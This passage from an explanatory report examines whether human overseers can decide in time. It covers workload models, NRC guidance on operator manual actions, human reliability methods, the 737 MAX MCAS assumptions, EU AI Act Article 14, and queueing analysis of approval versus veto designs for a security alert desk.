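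If the software is wrong about one alert in ten, and finding the real cause takes another minute, the average time per alert rises only to 56 seconds, but every alert the software gets wrong exceeds the limit. If the steps are independent, the share of alerts that exceed the limit rises from 19% to 27%.

Simulations can also include bursts of requests and operators who slow down under pressure, which the queue formula leaves out. *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling and Evaluation of Adaptive Automation Invoking and Revoking* (Rusnock, 2013) simulated an operator who watches reports from several uncrewed vehicles for threats and changes. The predicted workload correlated highly with people's own ratings and matched them better than many physiological measures did.

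Rusnock then used the model to test automation that switches on when workload gets high. Switching it off after a set time reduced workload most, while switching it off when workload fell below a threshold was better for situation awareness. Testing every rule on people would have taken far longer. However, Rusnock had human-performance data from a laboratory study of the same job, and designers of a new system rarely have comparable data.

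### AI agents that fill in the questionnaire

*Synthetic TLX*, a September 2026 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could forecast people's NASA-TLX ratings. Each of the 162 participants did one of three jobs: drafting an email from an attachment, buying particular items on a mock shopping site, or solving a mystery by requesting files from a chatbot. They did a plain version of the job, one that was harder in itself, and one that was poorly presented. In the email job, for example, the harder version had more details to include, and the poorly presented version buried the details in dense text.

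Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same versions. The researchers told some agents to answer as an AI and others to imagine they were human. Some agents only read the materials, including the website's code, while others did the job before rating it.

The agents' ratings matched people's best when the agents imagined being a person and did the job themselves. The correlation reached .834 for the chatbot job. That figure combines all six NASA-TLX scales, so part of it may only reflect the agents recognising that desk work is not physically demanding.

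Like the participants, the agents rated both difficult versions of each job as more work than the plain one, but the two groups disagreed about which was harder. Participants found the email job hardest when it had more details, although that difference was only marginally significant, and the shopping job hardest when the site had a poor layout. The agents ranked the two difficult versions in the opposite order for both jobs, whichever instructions they had. When the best-matching agents explained their ratings of the email job, they did not mention the larger number of details to include.

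Agents also underestimated the workload of the two text-based jobs and mostly overestimated that of the shopping site. They tended to exaggerate the effect of added difficulty, especially when they had only read the materials.

To correct the sizes, the researchers fitted a straight line that converts agents' scores into human ones:

corrected score = *a* + *b* × agent's score

This *calibration* substantially reduced the average error, but the researchers tested the line on the same human ratings they had fitted it to, so it would probably do less well on a new job. Calibration also can't correct the ranking if *b* is positive, because a higher score stays higher after the conversion. The agents would still rate the wrong version as worse.

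That limits what agents can do for decision-support software, where designers often have to choose between showing more evidence and showing less of it more clearly. The agents could probably flag a new version that is much harder to use than the last. The researchers suggest using them to improve a design before recruiting participants, which seems reasonable for office software. The study included no emergencies, so it offers little guidance on control rooms.

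### Which method to use when

| Stage of design | What designers have | Useful method |
|---|---|---|
| First ideas | An older system and the people who use it | Comparison and operators' forecasts |
| Tasks shared out between people and software | A list of steps with rough times | Timeline analysis and channel scores |
| Screens drawn | Exact layouts | Keystroke-level estimates |
| Clickable prototype | Some measured times and error rates | Task-network simulation, AI agents |

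Operators can forecast workload surprisingly well. In a 1984 study by Eggleston, one group of pilots rated the workload of several proposed aircraft designs after talking through a mission, and another group rated the same designs after flying them in a simulator. The two sets of ratings correlated at .85. Operators' forecasts for fault-diagnosis software may be less accurate, because few operators have used such software, whereas pilots have flown many aircraft.

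*MIL-STD-46855A* requires engineers to keep these analyses up to date as the design changes. For the valve screen, the first number to replace is the 35 seconds for checking, because it takes up half the alert and was a guess. Engineers could get a better estimate in an afternoon by using a stopwatch to time a few operators as they check printed screens.

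## Testing whether a person can decide in time

Timing operators with a stopwatch and a few printed screens can show how long they usually take to check a diagnosis, but not whether a slow operator will respond in time to a fast-developing fault. That depends on the time available and the time required. *Time available* runs from the first cue that action is needed to the moment when it is too late. *Time required* is how long a person needs to notice the cue, diagnose the problem, decide, act and check that the action worked. It includes any wait while the operator handles earlier requests.

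### Feasible and reliable

The clearest method for comparing the two times comes from nuclear fire safety. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables for both the main and the backup equipment that operators needed to shut the reactor down safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to separate the two sets with fire barriers, or with distance and sprinklers. In the 1990s a widely used barrier material proved inadequate, and some plants relied instead on sending workers to set valves or breakers by hand, without NRC approval. The NRC therefore needed a way to judge whether manual action could replace a fire barrier.

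*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), published by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2007, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is *feasible* if a plant has shown that people can complete it within the time available. It is *reliable* if different crews can consistently complete it in time, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate. The NRC gives the example of a crew that succeeds once in three tries, which shows that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. With so few tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

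The NRC doesn't say what counts as a high success rate. The experts who advised it discussed being 95% confident that an action fails no more than 1% of the time, but they thought a specific target was impractical.

### The timeline from cue to harm

In one case the experts considered, a fire could make a reactor's relief valves open by mistake and let coolant escape. To prevent this, an operator pulls the fuses that power the valves.

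| Event | Duration | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| The crew detects and locates the fire | 5 min | 5 min |
| The control room gives an operator the procedure | 1 min | 6 min |
| The operator walks to the cabinet | 1 min | 7 min |
| The operator finds and pulls the fuses | 1 min | 8 min |
| The operator reports back | 1 min | 9 min |
| It becomes too late to act | – | 20 min |

The time required is 9 minutes and the time available is 20, which leaves 11 minutes. Engineers do a similar timeline analysis on paper, but here a crew has to perform the action and confirm the times.

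If the plan is to respond once a valve opens, the crew's available time starts when the valve opens, not when the fire starts. The valve could open before the crew has located the fire. The NRC tells analysts to assume the starting point that leaves the crew the least time. Similarly, if decision-support software takes two minutes to recognise a pressure rise, the operator has two minutes less to respond when the alert appears.

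### How much extra time

A demonstration usually goes better than a real emergency. Corridors aren't filled with smoke for a test, and operators may not be allowed to turn the actual valve while the plant is running at full power. In an emergency, they may also meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel or a faulty radio. Some people are slower than others, and some get flustered in breathing apparatus. The NRC lets a plant account for these differences by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the time required, or by adding time for each source of uncertainty.

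In 2004, the NRC convened six experts, including inspectors, risk analysts, a human factors specialist and a former plant operator, to estimate how much time to add. A search had found no data they could use directly, so they worked through example fires. Each expert privately estimated the delay, explained the estimate to the others and could then revise it.

For the fuse example, the first estimates of the extra time ranged from 1 to 30 minutes. After the discussion they ranged from 9 to 18, and five of the six experts chose to roughly double the original 9 minutes. A more complicated job, with two operators working in different rooms, took 24 minutes on paper. The experts put the realistic total at 28 to 46 minutes.

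They concluded that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in a demonstration. The fuse example just passes, because 20 minutes are available and twice the measured time is 18 minutes.

This factor of two is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for it is thin. The experts moved closer to agreement after hearing one another, which could reflect better reasoning or the influence of a persuasive colleague, a risk the NRC acknowledges. The NRC does not require plants to use the factor, and abandoned a planned regulation that would have included it.

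The factor of two applies to times measured in a demonstration, so doubling a guess would not be enough. The experts knew of a complex job that people expected to take 30 minutes but that took nearly 90 when a crew tried it.

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan its staff use to review reactor designs, gives another way to set the margin, which can equal the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. This suits decision-support software well, because the designer can ask how long a person would need to recover after accepting a wrong diagnosis. If the margin is under about 30 minutes, the NRC looks more closely and expects at least two methods of checking the estimate.

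### What else has to be in place

Enough time is useless if the operator can't see the gauge or reach the valve. The NRC therefore has further criteria, most of which apply well beyond fires:

- **Surroundings.** People must be able to work in the heat, noise, light and radiation they would meet, both at the valve and on the way there.
- **Equipment.** The fire must not have damaged whatever the operator needs to use.
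- **Indications.** Instruments must show that action is needed, which action it is, and whether it worked.
- **Communications and tools.** Radios, keys, ladders and protective clothing must work and be in a known place.
- **Procedures and training.** Written steps must cover the action, and everyone who might perform it must have practised.
- **Staffing.** The person must not have another job at the same time, such as fighting the fire.

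The criteria for indications and staffing are the easiest to overlook with software. If the program that diagnoses a fault also supplies the only display of the readings, an operator has no independent way to notice a wrong diagnosis. A company that counts a supervisor as available for emergencies should check what else that supervisor will be doing during one.

### The timed demonstration

The NRC wants a plant to demonstrate an action before relying on it. The plant picks one established crew at random and may not choose only from crews that have just trained. Tools stay where they normally are. Operators start from where they would typically be, even if that is the far side of the plant, and first finish any task they would have to finish in reality. The control-room crew responds to simulated alarms, and an observer times the response from when the fire is detected to when the crew confirms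 that the action worked.

An action needs repeat demonstrations if it is complicated, for example because several people must coordinate or the indications are ambiguous. If the crew runs out of time, the plant can change the action, perhaps by adding people or moving the tools closer, and repeat the demonstration. Otherwise it has to find another form of protection.

A test with one crew can show that an action is feasible, but the time margin has to be large enough to cover every other crew. The NRC's 2016 guidance is stricter for actions that a plant's safety analysis depends on. All crews do the task in a full simulator, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. The crews' average time must also be no longer than the designers' estimate. Afterwards, the plant keeps monitoring whether operators can still perform the action. If no manual plan works, the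 designers should consider automating it.

The amount of testing can also depend on the stakes. In the NRC's *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions* (2000), actions whose failure would most increase the risk of reactor damage get a detailed review, and low-risk actions get no human factors review.

### Is NUREG-1852 still current?

NUREG-1852 is still current as guidance for NRC staff. It was never a binding rule, and a plant that meets its criteria may still need an exemption from the fire regulations. The NRC's 2016 review plan lists it as a source of acceptance criteria for important human actions, and the NRC's page for it names no replacement. The latest revision of *Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), the NRC's main guide on the subject, mostly corrected typing errors. Plants can still apply for fire protection exemptions, which NUREG-1852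 was written to help staff review. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*, many of these requests no longer need a separate environmental assessment under a rule that took effect in April 2026.

The position could change soon. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of its reactor regulation, after a presidential order to revise its rules and guidance. Its chairman expected the commission to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

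### When both times vary

NUREG-1852 handles uncertainty by assuming a short time available and adding a margin to the time required. Another approach is to treat both times as ranges and calculate how often the time required exceeds the time available.

Suppose the valve operator needs 6 minutes on average to deal with a pressure fault, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The tank takes 10 minutes on average to reach its limit, with a standard deviation of 1, because pressure climbs faster on some days than on others. The average margin is 10 − 6 = 4 minutes. If the two times are independent and each follows a bell curve, the margin does too, and its standard deviation is

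√(2² + 1²) = 2.24 minutes

The operator is too late when the margin is below zero, which is 4 / 2.24 = 1.79 standard deviations below the average margin. This happens for about 3.7% of faults, or one in 27.

The result depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of cases too late |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.7% |
| The tank always takes exactly 10 minutes | 2.3% |
| The operator's times have a long tail of slow cases | 5.0% |
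| Faster faults also tend to be harder to diagnose (correlation −0.5) | 6.5% |
| The operator's times vary more (standard deviation of 3 minutes) | 10.3% |

The third and fourth rows are probably closer to real life than the first. People can take much longer than usual but can't take less than zero time, so their times usually have a long tail on the slow side. The figure uses a lognormal distribution, a standard curve with that shape. A severe fault may also both raise the pressure quickly and set off more alarms. Software that is usually quick but occasionally wrong spreads the times out further.

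Making the operator more consistent can therefore reduce late responses more than making the operator faster. Cutting the operator's average time by a minute would reduce late responses from 3.7% to 1.3%. Halving the standard deviation to 1 minute, with the same 6-minute average, would reduce them to 0.2%.

### From time to the probability of error

A decision made in time doesn't help if it is wrong. *Human reliability analysis* estimates the probability that people fail at a task for any reason, so that engineers can include that probability when they calculate a plant's overall risk.

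SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, is one of the simpler methods. It starts with a basic failure probability of 1 in 100 for a diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for an action. The analyst then multiplies this by figures for eight conditions, including stress, complexity, training and procedures. Time is the condition with the widest range of effects. For a diagnosis, the multipliers are:

| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier |
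|---|---|
| Not enough | Failure is certain |
| Barely enough, about two-thirds of the usual time | 10 |
| The usual time | 1 |
| Up to twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 |
| More than twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 |

If the time is barely enough (a multiplier of 10) and stress is high (a multiplier of 2), the probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 20%. The calculation takes a minute, but the time categories are coarse. Rating the time as "barely enough" instead of "usual" raises the result tenfold, although the two situations may differ by only a few minutes.

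A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, separates running out of time from making a mistake. It first estimates *P*t, the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, from the same kind of overlapping ranges as in the tank example. It then estimates *P*c, the probability that people fail even though they have enough time, by considering how they might go wrong in detecting, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams. The two combine as

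probability of failure = 1 − (1 − *P*t)(1 − *P*c)

With *P*t at 3.7% and *P*c at 2%, the total is 1 − 0.963 × 0.98 = 5.6%. Separating the two helps a designer choose a remedy, because extra minutes reduce *P*t, while a clearer display may do more to reduce *P*c.

The main criticism of these methods is that their numbers look more precise than the data justify. Serious accidents are rare, so there are few failures in real accidents to draw on. SPAR-H took many of its values from older methods, which relied heavily on expert judgement. IDHEAS-ECA has a broader base of published evidence, but much of it comes from laboratory tasks and other industries, and the analyst has to judge how well it applies to a control room. The time estimates often come from interviews with operators, who tend to be optimistic.

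Tests against real crews support the criticism. The International HRA Empirical Study compared the predictions of many methods with what licensed crews did in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Different methods often gave very different probabilities for the same action. A later American study found that teams of analysts using the same method also disagreed. These methods are more useful for identifying which condition is most likely to cause failure than for proving that a failure rate is, say, 0.3% rather than 3%. None of them has much data on people checking AI advice.

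### How many successes are enough

A team that doesn't trust a model can run the task many times instead. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%, so after 59 straight successes the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Fifty-eight successes aren't enough, because the chance is 5.1%.

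| Successes in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With one failure, the team needs 93 trials to support the same 5% claim. It must also choose the number of trials beforehand, because continuing until the results look good raises the chance of passing by luck.

The table shows that a single demonstration proves little. Even if a plant tests all six of its crews and they all succeed, the count alone can't rule out a failure rate of 39%. Having each crew repeat the task ten times only partly solves this, because crews learn from repetition, and sixty trials by six crews provide less evidence about a seventh crew than sixty trials by sixty crews would.

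Recording how long each operator takes is more informative than recording only whether they finish in time. Suppose 20 operators take 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and their times follow a bell curve. A standard statistical table gives a multiplier of 2.4 for 20 operators, so the team can be 95% confident that at least 95% of operators would finish within 6 + 2.4 × 2 = 10.8 minutes. If the tank allows 20 minutes, these 20 trials are good evidence that operators can decide in time. If it allows 10, the design fails the test even if all 20 operators finished in time. The calculation assumes a bell curve, so a few very slow operators can make it unreliable.

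### The pilots who were supposed to respond at once

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers assume a response time without testing it properly. Its MCAS software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail, and a false reading from a single sensor could set it off. This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

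Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and immediately counter it, first with the normal controls and then, if necessary, with a memorised procedure for cutting power to the tail motor. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

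Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the tail. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent problems at once. MCAS could also start again five seconds after a pilot corrected it. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times without cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, about half a minute after MCAS first moved the tail, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand.

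A third crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before its crash. They cut the electric power to the stabilizer trim and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. One crew in three succeeded, so the response was feasible but not demonstrably reliable by the NRC's definitions.

Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts pilots would face at once, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It wanted the same check for other airliners whose assessments relied on immediate pilot action. It also called for better ways, developed with help from human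 factors experts, to test assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

Testers of decision-support software can easily repeat Boeing's mistake. If they show people one wrong recommendation with no other alarms, they measure only the response to that error. In a real failure, the fault that caused the wrong recommendation may also set off other alarms.

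### What European law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls safety equipment in the gas supply. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

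Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

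| | NUREG-1852 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Information the person needs | Instruments that show the need for action and its result | Ability to understand the system and interpret its output |
| Over-reliance on the machine | Not covered | The person must be able to stay aware of it |
| Means of stepping in | Working, reachable equipment | Ability to override, reverse or stop the system |
| Time available and time required | Estimated and compared, with extra time | Not mentioned |
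| Timed demonstration | At least one, by a randomly chosen crew | Not required |

Article 14 covers automation bias better than the nuclear guidance, where it was less relevant because operators were mostly turning valves. But Article 14 doesn't require a timed test. The closest requirement is in Article 9, which obliges providers to test high-risk systems against measures and probability thresholds that they define in advance. A provider could choose "the share of harmful outputs that a trained person stops in time" as one of those measures, but it doesn't have to.

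A regulator could argue that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system that can cause harm in five seconds if they need thirty seconds to understand what it is doing. To answer that, the provider would need to know both how quickly the system can cause harm and how long people take to understand it.

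## A worked feasibility analysis and the design choices it leaves

A person who can handle one case well within the time limit may still fall behind when cases queue. The invented example below combines the time limit, the review time and the queue.

A company's security software looks for computers that attackers may have taken over. When it suspects one, it recommends disconnecting that computer from the network, and a reviewer approves or refuses. Alerts arrive at random, 24 an hour on average. A careful review takes 2 minutes on average, and review times are exponentially distributed, as in the approval queue. An attacker starts copying files after 10 minutes, so a review that finishes later is too late.

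### One reviewer and 24 alerts an hour

A single alert is easy to review in time. The 10 minutes available are five times the average review time, and only about 0.7% of reviews take longer than that on their own. One timed demonstration would almost certainly succeed, which would show that the task is feasible but not that it can be done reliably.

With 24 alerts an hour, utilisation is 24 × 2 / 60 = 80%. The queue formula gives an average time to completion of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 minutes, exactly the limit. Under these assumptions, completion times also follow an exponential distribution. If *W* is the average time to completion and *T* is the limit,

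share late = e^(−*T*/*W*)

When the mean time from an alert's arrival to its completion and the deadline are both 10 minutes, e^(−1) = 37% of alerts finish late. That is about nine alerts an hour, although the reviewer is idle for 12 minutes of that hour.

Even at the 70% utilisation ceiling, or 21 alerts an hour, 22% of this desk's alerts would still finish late. To cut that to 5%, the company would have to reduce the load to 12 alerts an hour, or 40% utilisation. The right ceiling depends on how long a case can wait, which utilisation alone does not measure.

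### Changing the screen, the alerts or the staff

The designers consider three changes: a panel that explains each recommendation and takes 24 seconds to read, a filter that removes half the alerts before anyone sees them, and a second reviewer who takes cases from the same queue.

| Design | Utilisation | Average time to completion | Late in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10 min | 37% |
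| One reviewer with the panel | 96% | 60 min | 85% |
| One reviewer with the filter | 40% | 3.3 min | 5% |
| Two reviewers | 40% each | 2.4 min | 1.2% |
| Two reviewers with the panel | 48% each | 3.1 min | 3.4% |

Reading the panel makes each review 20% longer, but the average time to completion grows sixfold because the reviewer had so little spare time. Suppose the panel raises the share of hacked computers that reviewers recognise from 85% to 95%. One reviewer then deals correctly and in time with 63% × 85% = 54% of hacked computers without the panel, and about 15% with it. With two reviewers, the panel raises the figure from 84% to 92%. A test on single cases, with no queue, would make the panel look worthwhile in both situations.

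The filter leaves 5% of cases late, but it will sometimes discard a real one. If it discards 2% of hacked computers, the share lost or late is 2% + 98% × 5% = 6.9%. That is much better than 37%, though people eventually look at late cases and never look at discarded ones.

The 2% is also hard to check. Suppose one alert in ten is real, so the desk gets 2.4 real cases an hour. The filter then discards 12 alerts an hour, of which about one in 250 is real. If the reviewer checks a tenth of the discarded alerts, it will take about 200 hours of operation to find one mistake. Testing the filter on past attacks whose outcome the company already knows would be quicker, but the company would learn less about new kinds of attack.

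**The second reviewer.** Two reviewers who share a queue do better than two who each take half the alerts. With separate queues, 5% of cases finish late, as with the filter, because an alert can wait for one reviewer while the other is free. With a shared queue of utilisation ρ per person, the chance that a new alert finds both busy is

2ρ² / (1 + ρ) = 2 × 0.4² / 1.4 = 23%

A third reviewer would reduce the late share only from 1.2% to about 0.7%, because that share of reviews takes too long even with no queue. The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two people taking different cases. If both have to confirm every disconnection, as European law will require for some biometric matches, each has to review all 24 alerts and utilisation stays at 80%.

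### What the long-run figures leave out

A long-run figure describes a queue that has had time to settle. This takes a few hours at 80% utilisation but days at 96%, so a shift may end first. If each eight-hour shift starts with an empty queue, roughly two-thirds of alerts would be late with the panel, rather than the long-run 85%. If the queue carries over between shifts, the share moves towards 85%.

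Reviewers who speed up under pressure can also keep the real queue shorter than the formula predicts. If the late share is far below the calculated one, that is a reason to test the reviewers with planted errors.

The variation in review times matters nearly as much as the average. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average time to completion would be 6 minutes and about 15% of cases would be late. The company could get part of that benefit by passing reviews to a specialist after, say, five minutes, as long as the specialist has time.

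The most optimistic assumption is probably that alerts arrive at random, because one intruder can set off many. If 20 arrive together, reviewing them is 40 minutes of work. One reviewer would finish about five in time, and two would finish about ten. Designers should therefore run the calculation for a plausible attack as well as an ordinary hour.

### From approval to veto

The company could put the reviewer on the loop instead. The software would announce that it plans to disconnect a computer, then do so after 10 minutes unless the reviewer refuses. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

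Switching from approval to veto changes only what happens when a review finishes late. The same alerts arrive, a careful review still takes two minutes, and 37% of reviews still finish late. If nobody has decided in time, a computer stays connected under approval, whereas under veto the software disconnects it without review.

If one alert in ten is real, the nine late cases in an average hour include about one hacked computer and eight healthy ones. Requiring approval leaves the hacked one connected too long, while a veto system disconnects the eight healthy ones. Because the times follow an exponential pattern, a case that has already waited 10 minutes takes another 10 on average, so a healthy computer would be offline for about 10 minutes before the reviewer restored it.

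The software could also act first, like the valve with the chime, and let the reviewer undo it. It would then take every hacked computer it detects offline immediately. It would also take offline every healthy computer that sets off an alert, about 22 an hour for an average of 10 minutes each, so three or four would be wrongly offline at any moment.

A company that adopts veto can truthfully report that a person can stop every disconnection, but it should also report how many happen before anyone has reviewed the case. The reviews may also get worse, since people in the drone experiment left more of the software's errors uncorrected under veto.

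### Dropping expired cases

Under either arrangement, the reviewer spends much of the day on cases that are already past their deadline, which makes the next cases late too. The alternative is to remove a case from the queue when its 10 minutes are up, even if the reviewer is halfway through it.

For this desk, if *L* is the share that would have been late without dropping (37%), the share that expires is

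(1 − ρ)*L* / (1 − ρ*L*) = 0.2 × 0.37 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.37) = 10%

Now 90% of alerts get a review in time, up from 63%, with no extra staff. Utilisation falls to 72% because the reviewer no longer finishes expired cases. With the explanation panel, the share of alerts reviewed in time rises from 15% to 82%. The panel then makes little difference for a single reviewer, with 78% of hacked computers dealt with correctly and in time, compared with 76% without it.

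*Heavy traffic analysis for EDF queues with reneging* (Kruk, Lehoczky and colleagues, 2011) derives formulas that do not require exponential times, but they are approximations for systems that are busy nearly all the time. For this desk at 80%, they give about 15% of work lost with dropping, compared with 38% late without it. They overstate the loss but get the direction and rough size of the improvement right.

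They also proved that, when cases have different time limits, always taking the case closest to its deadline loses the least work. A security desk should adopt this rule with care because it minimizes lost minutes of work, not harm. An ordinary laptop with one minute left would go ahead of a critical server with two minutes left.

A late case still gets reviewed eventually, but a dropped case keeps the default until somebody acts on it. Under approval, a hacked computer stays connected, perhaps for days, while under veto a healthy computer stays offline until its user complains. The company therefore needs to choose the default carefully and have someone go through the dropped cases later, outside the queue.

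### Choosing the safer default

The better default depends on the chance that the alert is real and on the cost of each mistake. Let

- *p* be the probability that the computer is hacked;
- *a* be the cost of wrong action, here disconnecting a healthy computer;
- *d* be the cost of delay, here leaving a hacked one connected.

If the default is no action, the expected cost of a late case is *p* × *d*. If the default is to disconnect, it is (1 − *p*) × *a*. Disconnecting is cheaper when

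*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *a*

and rearranging gives

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *d*)

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) uses the same threshold, with extra terms for any penalty on correct decisions. In its radar experiment, the penalty was 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, so the threshold was 8 / (8 + 12) = 40%.

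Two computers on the same network can need opposite defaults. Suppose that leaving any hacked computer connected does 20 units of harm, and that one alert in ten is real.

| Computer | Cost of wrong disconnection | Threshold | Safer default at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1 | 4.8% | Disconnect |
| Server that processes every order | 10 | 33% | Leave connected |

An irreversible action has a very high *a*, which pushes the threshold towards 100% and makes doing nothing the safer default unless delay is just as serious. The software could also take a partial action, such as blocking the server's traffic to the outside world while leaving it running inside the company. If that costs 1 unit when the server is healthy and still leaves 4 units of harm when it is hacked, the expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, compared with 2 for no action and 9 for full disconnection.

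The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*. The average over all alerts is a poor estimate for a particular alert, and the software's confidence helps only if about 10% of the alerts it rates at 10% are real. Late cases may also be more likely than average to be real, because queues are longest during bursts and a burst may be a real attack.

An attacker can also exploit either default with a flood of false alerts, which delays review of the one that matters under approval and makes the company disconnect its own computers under veto. Limiting how many computers the software may disconnect in an hour without review would contain the second problem.

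### Shifting work as load rises

The designs so far divide the work in the same way all day. *Adaptive allocation*, also called adaptive automation, gives the machine more of the work when the person's load is high and returns it when the load falls. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, lists four conditions for it from earlier research: the job has several tasks, the demands vary over time, software can do some of the person's tasks, and the person is present, which excludes an empty control room.

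The simplest trigger is the length of the queue. At the alert desk, an alert that arrives when two others are unfinished has a 12% chance of being late, and one that arrives when four are unfinished has a 44% chance. If the software decided a case itself whenever a new alert arrived and three were already unfinished, it would decide about 17% of alerts, and about another 4% would get a late review.

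Dropping expired cases leaves fewer cases (10%) without a timely review. But it doesn't control which cases those are, whereas an adaptive rule can leave the clearest cases to the software.

### Choosing which cases to refer

Kaza and colleagues worked out how to make that choice. For each case, their software calculates a *referral index*:

index = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the person decides at this load

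The method refers the cases with the highest indexes and repeats the calculation for every possible number of referrals to find the number with the lowest cost. The second term rises with workload because busy people make more mistakes.

Their costs are 8 for disconnecting a healthy computer and 12 for leaving a hacked one connected. Suppose a reviewer recognises 85% of hacked computers and wrongly disconnects 5% of healthy ones. If a computer has a 40% chance of being hacked, the software's best decision costs 4.8 on average and the reviewer's costs 0.96, so the index is 3.84. If the chance is 2%, the average costs are 0.24 and 0.43, so the index is −0.19 and the software should decide. If overload makes the reviewer recognise only 60% of hacked computers and wrongly disconnect 20% of healthy ones, the index for the computer with a 40% chance halves to 1.92.

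To test the rule, the researchers first measured how accurately people classified 6, 9, 12 or 15 radar objects as hostile or not in two minutes. A separate group then worked through batches of 30 objects, with the software referring some to them and classifying the rest. The software either used the index to choose which objects to refer or referred seven at random. Every participant's average cost was lower with the index, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

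The test shows more about choosing the right cases than about adapting to load, because the comparison policy ignored the software's information about each object. In the researchers' simulations, a policy that always referred the same number of cases but chose them by the index did almost as well as the full rule. This is useful for designers because a fixed number is easier to staff and explain. The researchers also discarded participants who completed less than 55% of their tasks, including 10 of the 28 in the first experiment. Load may have affected these people most, so the experiments could understate the decline in accuracy.

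### Measuring the operator's load

Queue length doesn't reflect how hard the cases are or how tired the reviewer is, so some researchers take measurements from the person. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, recorded brain activity from 12 trainee air traffic controllers in a realistic simulator. The software learned each person's pattern from an easy and a hard three-minute exercise. When its workload estimate passed a threshold, it hid aircraft that did not concern the controller's sector, showed only critical alarms, and made radio calls and collision warnings easier to spot.

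Each trainee handled one 15-minute scenario with this support available and one without. The support came on more often in the hard part than in the easy part. With it available, the estimated load was lower in the hard part, and the trainees responded faster over the whole scenario. Their NASA-TLX ratings were also lower, but not significantly (*p* = 0.068). The ratings covered the whole scenario, which could have diluted an effect on the hard part.

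The experiment lacks the comparison a designer most needs, with the same support switched on all the time. The benefit might therefore come entirely from a cleaner screen rather than from the brain signals. The researchers argue that permanent support could leave controllers with too little to do, but they did not test this.

Rauffet describes a stronger form of help for people operating a simulated swarm of drones. When workload was high, the software highlighted neglected areas and unread messages. When operators were overloaded, it also automatically inspected vehicles and sent drones to empty areas. The 24 participants processed more messages, detected more vehicles and spent less time at high load than people in an earlier experiment without the help.

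The software took over most when people were overloaded, but the time they spent overloaded did not change significantly. Rauffet attributes this to people searching better, finding more targets and so creating more work for themselves. Removing tasks can also lead to new ones. For example, a manager who sees shorter queues at the alert desk may send it more alerts.

### Estimating load from the surroundings

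Few workers would wear electrodes for a whole shift. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating workload without sensors on the body. Their example is a submarine sailor who operates the combat system and also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. Simple rules would estimate the sailor's load from data the submarine already records: its depth, the number of vessels around it, its manoeuvres and the state of its weapons. For instance, more than 15 tracked vessels, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load.

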